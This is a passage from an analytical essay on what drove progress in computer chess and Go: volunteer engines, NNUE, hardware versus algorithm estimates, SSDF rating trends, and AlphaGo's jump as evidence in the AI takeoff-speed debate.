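Jonathan Schaeffer explained his motives more clearly. His program Chinook became checkers champion in 1994 after Marion Tinsley, the best human player ever, withdrew from their match because of illness. They had drawn all six games, and Tinsley died the following year. In *How Checkers Was Solved*, Schaeffer says that people told him Chinook could never have beaten Tinsley. He wanted "to get rid of the ghost of Marion Tinsley," and worked "obsessively" until 2007 to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. He had a university salary, but he already had the title and no sponsor required the proof.

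### Leela Chess Zero and the shogi network

Volunteers also reproduced AlphaZero. DeepMind had described its method in 2017 but had not released the program. Early in 2018 Linscott and others started Leela Chess Zero, which they adapted from Leela Zero, a free Go program by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Volunteers ran the training games on their graphics cards. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish by 53½ points to 46½ in the final of the main championship for chess engines.

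DeepMind had trained AlphaZero's chess network in about nine hours with thousands of specialized chips. The unpaid volunteers were much slower, taking more than a year to win that championship even though they already knew that the method worked. But DeepMind published its results and moved on to other subjects, while the volunteers produced an engine that anybody could use and kept improving it.

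Stockfish's next large gain came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a shogi programmer, published a neural network that could run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its name, usually shortened to NNUE, means "efficiently updatable neural network." Each input to the network describes one piece on one square, together with the position of a king. Every such input i has a list of weights wᵢ, and the first layer of the network adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board:

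a = b + Σ wᵢ

where b is a fixed starting list. When a knight moves, the program does not need to repeat the whole sum. It calculates

a′ = a − w(knight on its old square) + w(knight on its new square)

A chess position can have 30 pieces besides the kings, so the program subtracts one list and adds another instead of adding up as many as 30. It adds them all up again only when a king moves. This made the network fast enough for alpha-beta search, which evaluates a great many positions.

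Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, ported the network to Stockfish, whose developers adopted it in August 2020. Fishtest games showed a gain of around 100 points. The developers later trained Stockfish's networks partly on games played by Leela, its main rival. This sharing was possible because both projects were open, unlike the commercial programs of the 1980s.

### Racing fruit flies

Critics accept that prestige and competition made programs stronger but argue that researchers learned less as a result. Well before Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1989) wrote in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had taken on "the characteristics of a sport and of a business." He gave a practical reason for this in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*. The tournament calendar encouraged programmers to plan only one to three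 years ahead, and sportsmen and businessmen had little reason to explain their improvements in scientific papers.

McCarthy's most famous version appeared in *Science* in June 1997, a month after Deep Blue had won. *AI as Sport*, a review of a book on computer chess, took up Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly *Drosophila*. McCarthy imagined that geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

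McCarthy supported the joke with three examples of human methods that tournament programmers had abandoned or never developed. One was ignoring unpromising moves. Programs did this until about 1969, when programmers found that examining every move worked better because the early programs sometimes discarded good moves. Another was reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar one had failed in a similar position, unless something relevant had changed, while programs of the 1990s rejected the same bad moves millions of times. The last was dividing a position into parts. He imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess by treating each area separately, but a program that always considered the whole board could not search deeply.

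Later events support only part of this list. Programmers did return to ignoring unpromising moves, because it won games. Modern engines such as Stockfish skip most moves or search them less deeply, and McCarthy added a note that Deep Blue had discarded some moves deep in its search. He was too confident about dividing the board, which he thought "absolutely necessary" for Go, but AlphaGo beat the best human players with networks that took in the whole board at once. His example of analogy has better support. In the 1991 panel, Tony Marsland of the University of Alberta found it remarkable that nobody had significantly improved the method in fifteen years, and that serious chess programs did not use even simple forms of it.

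Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, one of the programmers of Kaissa, made a related criticism in 1989. Ensmenger quotes their view that it was unfortunate for computer chess to have received "such a powerful idea so early in its formative stages." The idea, deep search with minimax, worked so well that programmers had little reason to look for another. In the book that reprinted their article, the next part was about Go and was titled "A New Drosophila for AI?", according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Computers Chess and Cognition*.

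In the 1991 panel, Schaeffer explained that faster programs won more games, so programmers could reliably benefit from making the move generator 10 percent faster. A program that learned chess for itself might take years and lose every tournament in the meantime. He called most current work "engineering, not science," and asked why nobody had built tools for describing chess knowledge or understood how errors in knowledge interact with search. He also believed that the usual methods would be inadequate to beat the world champion for a long time, but they succeeded six years later.

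The criticism assumes that researchers could have learned more if they had tried other methods. Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, was trying one with his program Morph, which learned patterns from its own games and looked only one move ahead, but it did not become a serious competitor. Six years later Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, reported that neural networks had worked very well in backgammon but generally less well in chess, checkers and Go. Computers of the time were probably too slow for self-taught chess programs to become strong, even if more people had worked on them. Tournaments may have delayed research on learning by a few years, but they were not the only obstacle.

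### Ideas that spread from chess

Some ideas from computer chess proved useful elsewhere. David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International listed several in the 1991 panel, and thought the number impressive given how little funding computer chess had received. His list included search methods and working backwards from finished games to build databases of perfect endgame play.

Iterative deepening is a good example. A program searches one half-move ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. Repeating the shallower searches adds little work. With 35 moves in each position, a full search four half-moves deep reaches 1,500,625 final positions, while the three shallower searches together reach 44,135, about 3 percent as many. The program always has a move ready, and it uses the results of the shallow searches to decide which moves to examine first,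 which makes alpha-beta pruning more effective. Researchers later used the same idea for puzzles and planning problems, where it finds a shortest solution with very little memory. Schaeffer also counted it among the real contributions of chess, though he doubted whether the results justified the effort.

Other claims of influence are weaker. The Computer History Museum notes that search is now part of navigation and many other programs, but its main example, a route-finding method called A*, came from a robot project, not a game. *AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau, 1999) summarizes a panel in which several speakers said that minimax itself has few uses outside games. Most practical problems do not include an opponent whose goals are exactly opposed to the program's. However, the summary credits early work on alpha-beta with helping to found the general theory of search.

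Psychologists also used chess to study memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. Max Euwe, a former world champion, could do this without a mistake, according to Dr. Dobb's, while weaker players made more errors. When the pieces stood on random squares, everyone did badly. Strong players evidently relied on recognizing familiar groups of pieces rather than on better general memory. Simon and Chase developed this idea in a 1973 article, which had been cited at least 981 times, according to Ensmenger. The fame of chess helped this research because psychologists could find many skilled players whose ratings were known. But the findings came from experiments on people, not from tournaments between programs.

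The computer scientist Monty Newborn, who wrote chess programs and organized tournaments, defended competition. He told Peterson that it let programmers test their ideas, that good ideas passed to the next generation of programs, and that "the bad ideas fizzled out." Marsland agreed, and recommended similar contests for programs that translate languages or prove theorems. According to the Computer History Museum, programmers freely shared alpha-beta, iterative deepening and other techniques at tournaments, so McCarthy's complaint about secrecy fits the makers of commercial machines better than the university teams.

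Early tournaments were nevertheless poor experiments. The 1993 computer championship had five rounds. If half the games are drawn, the average score over five games has a standard error of about 0.16 per game, or about 110 rating points. The competitors also used different computers, so a program with worse ideas could win because it ran on a faster machine. Fishtest, which tests one change at a time over thousands of games on equal hardware, fits Newborn's description much better.

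An idea that teaches researchers something but loses games will fail even a perfect test of playing strength. In 1989 McCarthy suggested adding contests to the existing ones, in which judges would choose difficult positions and the winner would be the program that found the answer after examining the fewest positions. In 1997 he proposed tournaments with one second per move on identical computers. Under these rules, programmers would have had to win prestige with better ideas instead of faster machines.

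## Hardware, algorithms and the chess rating record

A simpler explanation of progress in chess, which leaves out most of these sponsors, is that computers got faster. Chip makers sold ever faster processors to people who wanted them for accounts, letters and scientific calculations, and each new processor let chess programs search deeper with methods programmers already knew. If faster hardware is the main reason chess programs improved, they would have improved at much the same rate whoever supported them.

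If this explanation is right, ratings should show that a program's strength depends closely on the speed of its machine and that the best rating rises steadily while sponsors come and go.

### How many points a faster computer adds

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo in 2019. Up to 2006 they used results against people, and after that results from the world computer championship. They fitted a straight line to 31 programs:

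rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

The paper measures computing power for chess in positions per second. On its fitted logarithmic line, every tenfold increase adds 242 rating points, so each doubling adds 242 × log₁₀ 2, or about 73. The programs used on average 38 percent more computing power each year, which corresponds to 242 × log₁₀ 1.38, or about 34 points. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so increased computing power seems to account for about nine-tenths of the rise. The paper reports a similar figure, with computing power explaining 88 percent of the variation in ratings.

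Earlier estimates of the rating gain from speed were close to this. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built Belle, had versions of it play each other at different search depths. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra half-move added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. A program needed about six times the speed to search one half-move deeper, so a tenfold increase in speed added about 200 / log₁₀ 6, or 257 points. The Deep Blue team assumed 200 points when it planned its hardware.

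The 88 percent figure, however, may reflect more than faster hardware. Programs gained both speed and better ideas over time, so a line fitted only to speed also captures the effect of any ideas that arrived at the same time. Positions per second also depends on software, since a programmer can raise it by writing a faster move generator. Thompson and colleagues accept part of this, and describe their result as covering computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it." To establish cause and effect, they rely mainly on engineers' experiments, which show that extra calculation improves results but not how much of the historical rise came from it.

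In Go the same method gives a much looser fit. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation among 104 results since 1990. Experiments that Grace collected show that doubling the amount of computation made Go programs stronger, by around 100 points at first and less at higher levels. But the programs in these experiments, such as MoGo, already used Monte Carlo tree search, unlike those of the 1990s. Hardware built for other customers could improve a program's play only if the program's method could make use of it.

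### New programs on old machines

Comparing different programs on equal hardware is a better way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster machines. Grace gathered existing records from six areas of research on algorithms, including chess and Go, and compared total improvement with the likely contribution of hardware. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or about a third to a half of the total.

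For chess, Grace found an improvement of about 50 points a year over four decades. Her estimates of hardware's share were "very noisy" but consistent with about half of that improvement. She rejected the conclusion, implied by a calculation of David Levy and Monty Newborn's, that faster hardware explained all the progress between 1978 and 1989. They had calculated that the best ratings rose by 200 points for each extra half-move that faster hardware made possible, which is about what an extra half-move was worth. Grace thought this implausible because later programs differed so much in strength on equal machines. Rybka 4.1, for example, was about 200 points stronger than the version that had been the best engine in 2006.

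Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested how Stockfish 8, a chess engine released in 2016, would have performed on old computers. Its rating was 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move on a mid-2000s processor. Hippke then matched the engine against a copy with half as much time, measured the rating difference, halved the time again, and continued for twelve steps. The table gives some of the results.

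| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Doubling the speed added over 300 points to the slowest version's rating but only 14 to the fastest version's. A single figure, such as 73 points per doubling, does not show this difference.

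Hippke then used published speed tests to estimate when home computers could first examine that many positions. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. The programs people ran on home computers did not reach it until about 2006. In an earlier version of the experiment, the gap was closer to fifteen years than ten. Matching speeds to years is uncertain by a factor of a few, and differences in strength between copies of one engine may not hold exactly against other opponents.

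Even so, the result suggests that progress required new methods as well as faster computers. Home computers in 1997 were already fast enough to challenge Kasparov, but nobody had written a program that could do it. Yet Stockfish 8 would have been hard to write then, because its developers selected many of its improvements by playing millions of test games. Faster hardware helped them find better algorithms, and this gain counts entirely as algorithmic progress when programs are compared on equal machines.

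Programmers also design engines for the computers of their own time, so Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered a prize for an experiment to separate them. The experimenter would start with the old machine and reduce the new engine's computing power until it only just beat the old engine. Then, on the new machine, the experimenter would increase the old engine's computing power until it could beat the new one. If the new engine needed only 1 percent of the old machine's computing power, software would have become 100 times more efficient at the old task. If the old engine needed 10,000 times the new machine's computing power, that much larger ratio would also include adaptation to modern hardware.

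In the comments on Christiano's post, Hippke estimated that algorithms had contributed about 70 percent of the gain over 25 years, and computing power 30 percent. The estimate is based on Stockfish, which had gained about 700 points in eight years at constant computing power, compared with 375 points that Hippke attributed to faster machines. On these figures, algorithms account for 700 of 1,075 points, or 65 percent. Hippke put the increase in computing power at 400-fold, but at 70 points per doubling, 375 points correspond to about 40-fold. Doubling every 18 months for eight years also gives about 40-fold, so the 400 is probably a slip. Another participant warned that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate its progress, and Hippke described Stockfish's improvement as fast by historical standards. The estimate of the algorithms' share is therefore likely to be too high for the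 whole 25 years.

These estimates attribute between 12 and about 70 percent of progress to better programs. The lowest comes from a method that counts the effects of everything that improved alongside hardware as effects of hardware, and the highest is based on an engine that improved unusually fast. Grace's range of a third to a half is the most reasonable for the whole history, though she had the least precise data.

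### The Swedish ratings, 1984 to 2023

The Swedish chess computer association (SSDF) has the longest series of ratings that covers both commercial and volunteer programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the top rating at the end of each year for discontinuities, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest notable one was about four years, in 2008.

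The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, an average of (2935 − 1631) / 23 = 56.7 points a year. In 2008 it rose by 303 points, which equals 303 / 56.7, or 5.3 years of progress at that rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so the programs were about 4.3 years ahead of the trend.

If sponsors controlled the pace of progress, it should differ between periods with different sponsors. The next table divides the series where the main source of support changed.

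| Period | Main support for the best programs | Change in top rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | Competing makers of dedicated machines | 1631 to 2138 | 507 / 6 = 84.5 |
| 1990–1997 | Shrinking dedicated market, growing sales of PC programs | 2138 to 2418 | 280 / 7 = 40.0 |
| 1997–2007 | Sales of PC programs, after IBM had left | 2418 to 2935 | 517 / 10 = 51.7 |
| 2007–2008 | Sales of PC programs | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
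| 2008–2013 | Sales of PC programs | 3238 to 3241 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| 2013–2020 | Volunteers and one commercial rival | 3241 to 3573 | 332 / 7 = 47.4 |
| 2020–2023 | Mainly volunteers | 3573 to 3586 | 13 / 3 = 4.3 |

The Swedish list begins too late to cover the first years of the boom in dedicated chess computers. Estimates in *International Players Chess News* rise from below 1000 in 1977–78 to 2018 in 1984, a gain of at least 145 points a year. These estimates cannot be added directly to the Swedish series, because the Novag Super Constellation, the computer with the official American rating of 2018, is rated only 1631 on the Swedish list. AI Impacts could not find transparent sources for even earlier ratings in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

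On these figures, programs improved fastest while many companies were competing to sell dedicated machines, and the rate halved when that market declined. This is what the customer account predicts, but 196 of the 507 points gained from 1984 to 1990 came in the first year. Starting in 1985 reduces the rate to (2138 − 1827) / 5, or 62 points a year. Weak programs also gain more from each doubling of speed, as Hippke's experiment showed, so progress would probably have slowed even if sales had not fallen.

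IBM's departure from computer chess had no visible effect on the rating record. The top rating rose somewhat faster in the ten years after 1997 than in the seven years before, although Deep Blue itself never appeared on the rating list.

### The jump in 2008

The jump coincided exactly with new hardware. Until then the leading programs had run on a 1200 MHz Athlon processor with 256 megabytes of memory. In 2008 the association introduced a machine with four 2.4 GHz cores and two gigabytes of memory. The average program gained 120 points, according to Grace.

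The same list also had a new leader, Deep Rybka 3. Ratings on the CCRL and CEGT lists jumped at about that time too, although neither had changed its hardware. Hippke wrote in a comment that similar lists lacked the jump, but Grace's account is more reliable because Grace had examined archived copies of both. If new hardware accounts for 120 of the 303 points, the remaining 183 came from the program. Those 183 points equal 3.2 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a discontinuity of only about two years.

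Rybka was a commercial program that also owed much to Fruit's published code, so its 183-point leap alone cannot show how much the market contributed and how much shared code did. Robert Houdart, who wrote the later commercial engine Houdini, told an interviewer that open-source engines had helped him greatly. Grace looked for a general acceleration from such sharing and found none by 2013.

Grace was writing at the end of a period in which the top Swedish ratings had barely risen. Houdini was then the top-rated engine elsewhere but never led the Swedish list at the end of a year, so the association's choice of programs may explain part of the stagnation. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in Grace's comparison on equal hardware, the best engine of 2013 was only about 50 points ahead of Rybka 4.1.

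### Progress with the test machine held fixed

The association kept the same test machine for years at a time, which makes its list useful for separating the effects of software and hardware. All the year-end leaders from 2001 to 2007 ran on the same type of Athlon. The top rating still rose from 2709 to 2935, or 37.7 points a year, without faster test hardware.

Later periods need a correction for new machines. The association moved its leading programs to an eight-core computer in 2017 but kept using the older machine too. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) gives ratings for five engines on both. On the newer machine, Arasan 23.4 rated 79 points higher, Pedone 74, Chiron 30, and two versions of The Baron 58 and 28, an average gain of 54. Each rating has a margin of error of 30 points or more, so the average is more reliable than any single difference.

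| Period | Rise in top rating | Estimated gain from a new test machine | Remaining gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 226 | 0 | 226 / 6 = 37.7 |
| 2007–2013 | 306 | 120 | 186 / 6 = 31.0 |
| 2013–2020 | 332 | 54 | 278 / 7 = 39.7 |

New test machines thus account for about 174 of the 864 points gained between 2001 and 2020, or 20 percent. The share would be larger for somebody who bought a new computer every year, because the association upgraded its machines more slowly than home computers improved. The calculation also counts some gains as software progress even though they needed a lot of computing elsewhere. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) rated a version of Komodo with an efficiently updatable neural network more than 100 points above the best version without one. Such a network is small and runs quickly during a game, but training it may take a lot of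 computation.

The remaining gain is steady, at between 31 and 40 points a year. In the first of these periods, the leaders were all commercial programs. In the last, volunteers developed Stockfish, although the commercial engine Komodo led the list at the end of 2014, 2016 and 2017. Progress on this list did not slow or sharply accelerate when the best program became free, which suggests that sales were not essential and that volunteer testing was not far more effective than commercial work.

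### What a steady rate would mean

The rate stayed steady under such different sponsors, which suggests that no single sponsor controlled the long-run pace. A factor common to all the periods would explain it better. One possible factor is faster computers, which also let programmers test more ideas. Another is a growing stock of ideas, since each programmer could build on what earlier ones had published or what rivals had revealed in play.

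One incentive may also have replaced another, as when Richard Lang switched to PC programs or volunteers took up Stockfish. If there was always some good reason to work on chess, the rating could rise steadily even if progress would have stopped without one. The Swedish list can show whether a particular sponsor was indispensable, but not whether incentives in general were, because there has been no period without them since 1984.

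Checkers comes closer to such a test. Computers became much faster during the decades when most researchers ignored the game, and a minimax checkers program would have benefited from every improvement. Yet no program played for the world title until Chinook in 1992. Faster hardware did not produce a champion until somebody cared enough to write the program. Researchers never neglected chess in this way, which is probably why hardware seems to explain so much of its history.

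### Problems with the rating series

The chess ratings are also less reliable than a smooth curve suggests. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) copied its 1985 to 2019 values by hand from a Chess.com video because it could not get them in another format. AI Impacts used a different copy, which it had not verified. Many year-end leaders had played only a few hundred games.

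The association also recalibrated its scale often in its early years to match human ratings, and it lowered all its ratings by 100 points in August 2000, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*. The year-end figures hardly reflect this cut, since the top rating rose from 2594 in 1999 to 2607 in 2000 on the same type of machine. Either somebody later adjusted the older figures or a much stronger program hid the cut. If a stronger program hid it, the true gain from 1997 to 2007 was 617 points instead of 517, or about 62 a year. This 100-point correction is as large as most of the differences between periods after 1990.

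In the forum post *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that the scale had a deeper fault. Chess programs share strengths, such as short-range tactics, and weaknesses in strategy. A program that is slightly better at what they all do well will beat the others more often than its advantage against people would suggest. If he was right, ratings from games between programs exaggerate progress on the human scale. This would matter less for comparing periods, unless the size of the exaggeration changed over time.

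The opposite problem appears at the top of the list. In the last list of 2023, Sandin described the leading places as "extremely congested." Stockfish 16 was four points behind the leader, with a margin of error of about 50. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that good enough play always leads to a draw, so no program can rise far above 4000. The 4000 figure is a guess, but the reasoning helps explain why the top rating gained only 13 points from 2020 to 2023. Programmers may have kept improving their engines at the usual rate while the extra strength produced fewer and fewer wins.

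Leaving out laboratory machines distorts the test most. Nobody knows Deep Blue's rating, because it played so few games. Hippke estimated it at 2900 but called the choice somewhat arbitrary. At the end of 1996, the top rating on the Swedish list was 2337, and it had risen by an average of 58.8 points a year. Adding Deep Blue at 2900 in 1997 would have raised it by 563 points, equal to 9.6 years of progress at that rate. By the method used above for 2008, this is a discontinuity of 8.6 years, twice as large as the largest one on the actual list. Deep Blue would then have led the list until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902.

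This overstates the jump, because a list that included Deep Blue would also have included Deep Thought in 1988, which would have raised the trend before 1997. But a smooth trend in the ratings of commercial programs is still weak evidence against the influence of sponsors, because the association excluded the clearest case of a sponsor spending far more than the market would have paid.

### Who paid for the computing power

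Funding and hardware may be the same cause of progress in computer chess. Most chess programmers used processors that other customers had paid for, but somebody had to pay specifically for 480 custom chips or a week on a supercomputer. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the machines used for computer chess rose until Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. They argue that the machines' owners, in chess and the other fields studied, would not have spent so much unless convinced that more computing power improved results.

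At the estimated 242 rating points for a tenfold increase in computing power, a program needs 10^(100/242), or about 2.6 times as much computing power, to gain 100 points. A sponsor can pay for that increase at once, while a programmer with a fixed budget can get it by waiting about two years if speed doubles every 18 months. Gaining 242 points means paying for ten times as much computing power or waiting about five years.

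On this account, a sponsor's money buys a temporary lead, as IBM's did with Deep Blue, while commercial programs improved by 40 to 50 rating points a year both before and after Deep Blue's match. They kept improving at that rate when chess machines later became cheaper.

In Go, large machines became worth paying for only after Monte Carlo tree search was developed. The cost of the hardware used by the leading Go programs then peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers used supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

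## AlphaGo and the effect of a sudden rise in resources

Until 2014, most of the strongest Go programs were each the work of one or two people at a university or small business. That year Google bought DeepMind, a London company that assigned 15 to 20 people and hundreds of processors to Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in March 2016. No other classic board game went so quickly from little support to such a rich sponsor, so Go is the clearest test of what a rich sponsor can do.

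### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades and the nine professional ones. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. They took about thirty more years to reach the top. The early dates are partly guesswork, because the first programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

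From 1980 the best Go programs gained very roughly one amateur rank a year, and by 2012 they had reached about 5 dan. Much of the later gain came from the French work on Monte Carlo tree search. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), progress then stalled below professional strength.

DeepMind and others saw neural networks as a way forward. A timeline from the University of Alberta lists two groups that independently trained networks to predict experts' moves in 2014 and early 2015. One was at DeepMind, and the other was Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh, who did not have Google's backing.

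### DeepMind's team, method and aims

Google reportedly paid over $500 million for DeepMind, but that price was for a whole research company, not just a Go program. Some of the expertise behind AlphaGo came from universities. David Silver, who led the project, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, and Aja Huang had written a strong Go program as a student in Taiwan. The paper that described AlphaGo lists twenty authors.

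Training had three stages. First, DeepMind trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move, on 30 million positions from strong players' games on the KGS internet server. Each adjustment made the human's move more probable. The finished network predicted 57 percent of the human moves, compared with 44 percent for the best network from another group. This stage took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, graphics processors well suited to neural networks.

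In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely. After a week on 50 GPUs, it beat the original network in 80 percent of their games. In the third stage, the improved network played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind used positions from those games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

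During a game, AlphaGo used the policy network to decide which moves to search. It scored each new position at the edge of its search tree as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast play-out (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ is 0.5. If the network estimates 0.2 and the play-out ends in a win, the score is 0.6. Earlier Monte Carlo programs had only z, which is a very noisy guide.

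*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the neural networks played as well as the best Monte Carlo programs without using any search. The full program, AlphaGo, won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

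Google's stated aims mixed research with publicity. RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* quotes the announcement: "our goal is to beat the best human players, not just mimic them." In the same announcement, Google mentioned that DeepMind had made extensive use of Google Cloud Platform, its computer rental service. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, hoped that the methods would eventually help with problems such as climate modelling and disease. Two months after the Lee match, Google revealed that AlphaGo had played on the company's own TPUs.

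Nobody outside Google can say which aim mattered most. But DeepMind kept working on the general method after winning its famous match, which IBM did not do with Deep Blue. Google also paid for people and machines before anybody knew whether the project would succeed, while the Ing Prize would have paid only after a success.

### Brundage's analysis

On March 8, 2016, the day before the match against Lee Sedol began, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how surprising AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was. He argued that nobody could judge the new ideas in AlphaGo without first accounting for effort, hardware and data.

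DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program, darkforest. Brundage compared AlphaGo's team with those behind Deep Blue and Watson, and thought a large group of experts should be expected to make progress on a problem that so few had worked on.

The difference in hardware was larger still. Apart from darkforest, Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. DeepMind had tested the program on many configurations, and its rating rose from about 2200 on the smallest to well over 3000 on the largest, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage judged the version with one GPU to be only slightly better than the older programs Crazy Stone and Zen. It may have been no better than an experimental version of Zen that used neural networks and had briefly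 reached 7 dan on KGS that January.

Brundage could not tell how much the human games had contributed. DeepMind answered that question in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play and beat every earlier version.

He also doubted that the result had come as early as people claimed. Rémi Coulom had expected it to take another decade, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon." But Michael Bowling, who had led work on poker at Alberta, had told Brundage a year earlier that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off.

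Yamashita's forecast is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it looks. Brundage himself notes that the trend slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2014. After the slowdown, programs had to improve unusually fast to meet his original date.

Alex Champandard attended a gathering of game AI specialists about a year before AlphaGo's victory. He reported that those present generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. If he remembered correctly, people in the field already believed that they lacked resources.

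### What was left for new ideas

DeepMind's published ratings allow a closer look at the hardware argument. The figures below are rounded.

| Program | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1930 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2180 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2740 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3170 |

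More than half of the rise that Brundage describes came from adding a second GPU. With one GPU, the many parallel branches of the search probably had to queue for the same chip. With two, AlphaGo was already 810 points above Crazy Stone, equivalent to an expected score of 0.99. Going from 8 GPUs to a cluster of 280, about five doublings, added only 280 points, or some 55 per doubling. Those 280 points are less than a quarter of AlphaGo's 1,240-point lead over Crazy Stone.

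Brundage makes another comparison that suggests hardware was not the main cause. The largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on a single machine, and ranked about 5 dan on KGS. It had a policy network but no value network. Far fewer people also worked on it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the value network from the effect of the labour that made it work.

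When Huang announced the result on the computer Go mailing list, a programmer signing as Hideki praised both causes: "an interesting idea to train the value network and surprising power of the cloud!"

Later versions owed even more of their strength to software. In May 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that Master ran on a single TPU and used a tenth of the computation of the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind later reported that Master used four TPUs and the Lee version 48, which roughly matches Okun's ratio but not his single TPU. DeepMind rated Master more than 1,000 points higher than the Lee version.

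All these figures describe the hardware that AlphaGo used while playing. DeepMind also needed the 50 GPUs for training, and more machines for failed experiments that never appeared in a paper. In 2015, new ideas probably added several hundred points, and hardware for play a few hundred more. But Google's money also paid for the search for those ideas, so the software gains were partly due to funding.

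### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

In 2021 AlphaGo became a test case in a debate about how suddenly AI might become far more capable. Paul Christiano, who had offered the prize for separating chess software from hardware, expected mostly gradual change, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favourite examples and chess engines among Christiano's.

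Christiano argues that progress is smooth when many people work on a problem, because someone makes each improvement soon after it becomes possible. Large and fairly easy improvements remain available when few people work on it, so the first serious effort can make several at once. He said that DeepMind could advance so far in Go because hardly anyone had invested in it before.

He also tried to measure the jump. He took the earlier rate of progress as 200 rating points a year and put DeepMind's strongest program about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took five, which put the program 11 years ahead of schedule. After subtracting at least two years for more hardware during play and something for inflated ratings, he reached seven to nine years, but he settled on about ten as his overall guess. His first estimate, in handicap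 stones, had been five or six.

Ratings from self-play exaggerate such gains. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) explains that if each version only has to beat the one before it, the rating keeps climbing even when the program gets worse against older opponents. In the paper's own training run, a tournament among many versions revealed a decline that the self-play rating did not show. But even half of Christiano's figure would exceed the largest jump on the Swedish chess list, which was about four years.

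Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had added only a little to existing neural networks, tree search and fast chips, yet AlphaGo made a large jump in playing strength. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as writing that "it broke trends on Go performance." He also distrusted measuring progress in handicap stones, because people can usually find a scale afterwards on which progress looks smooth. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo.

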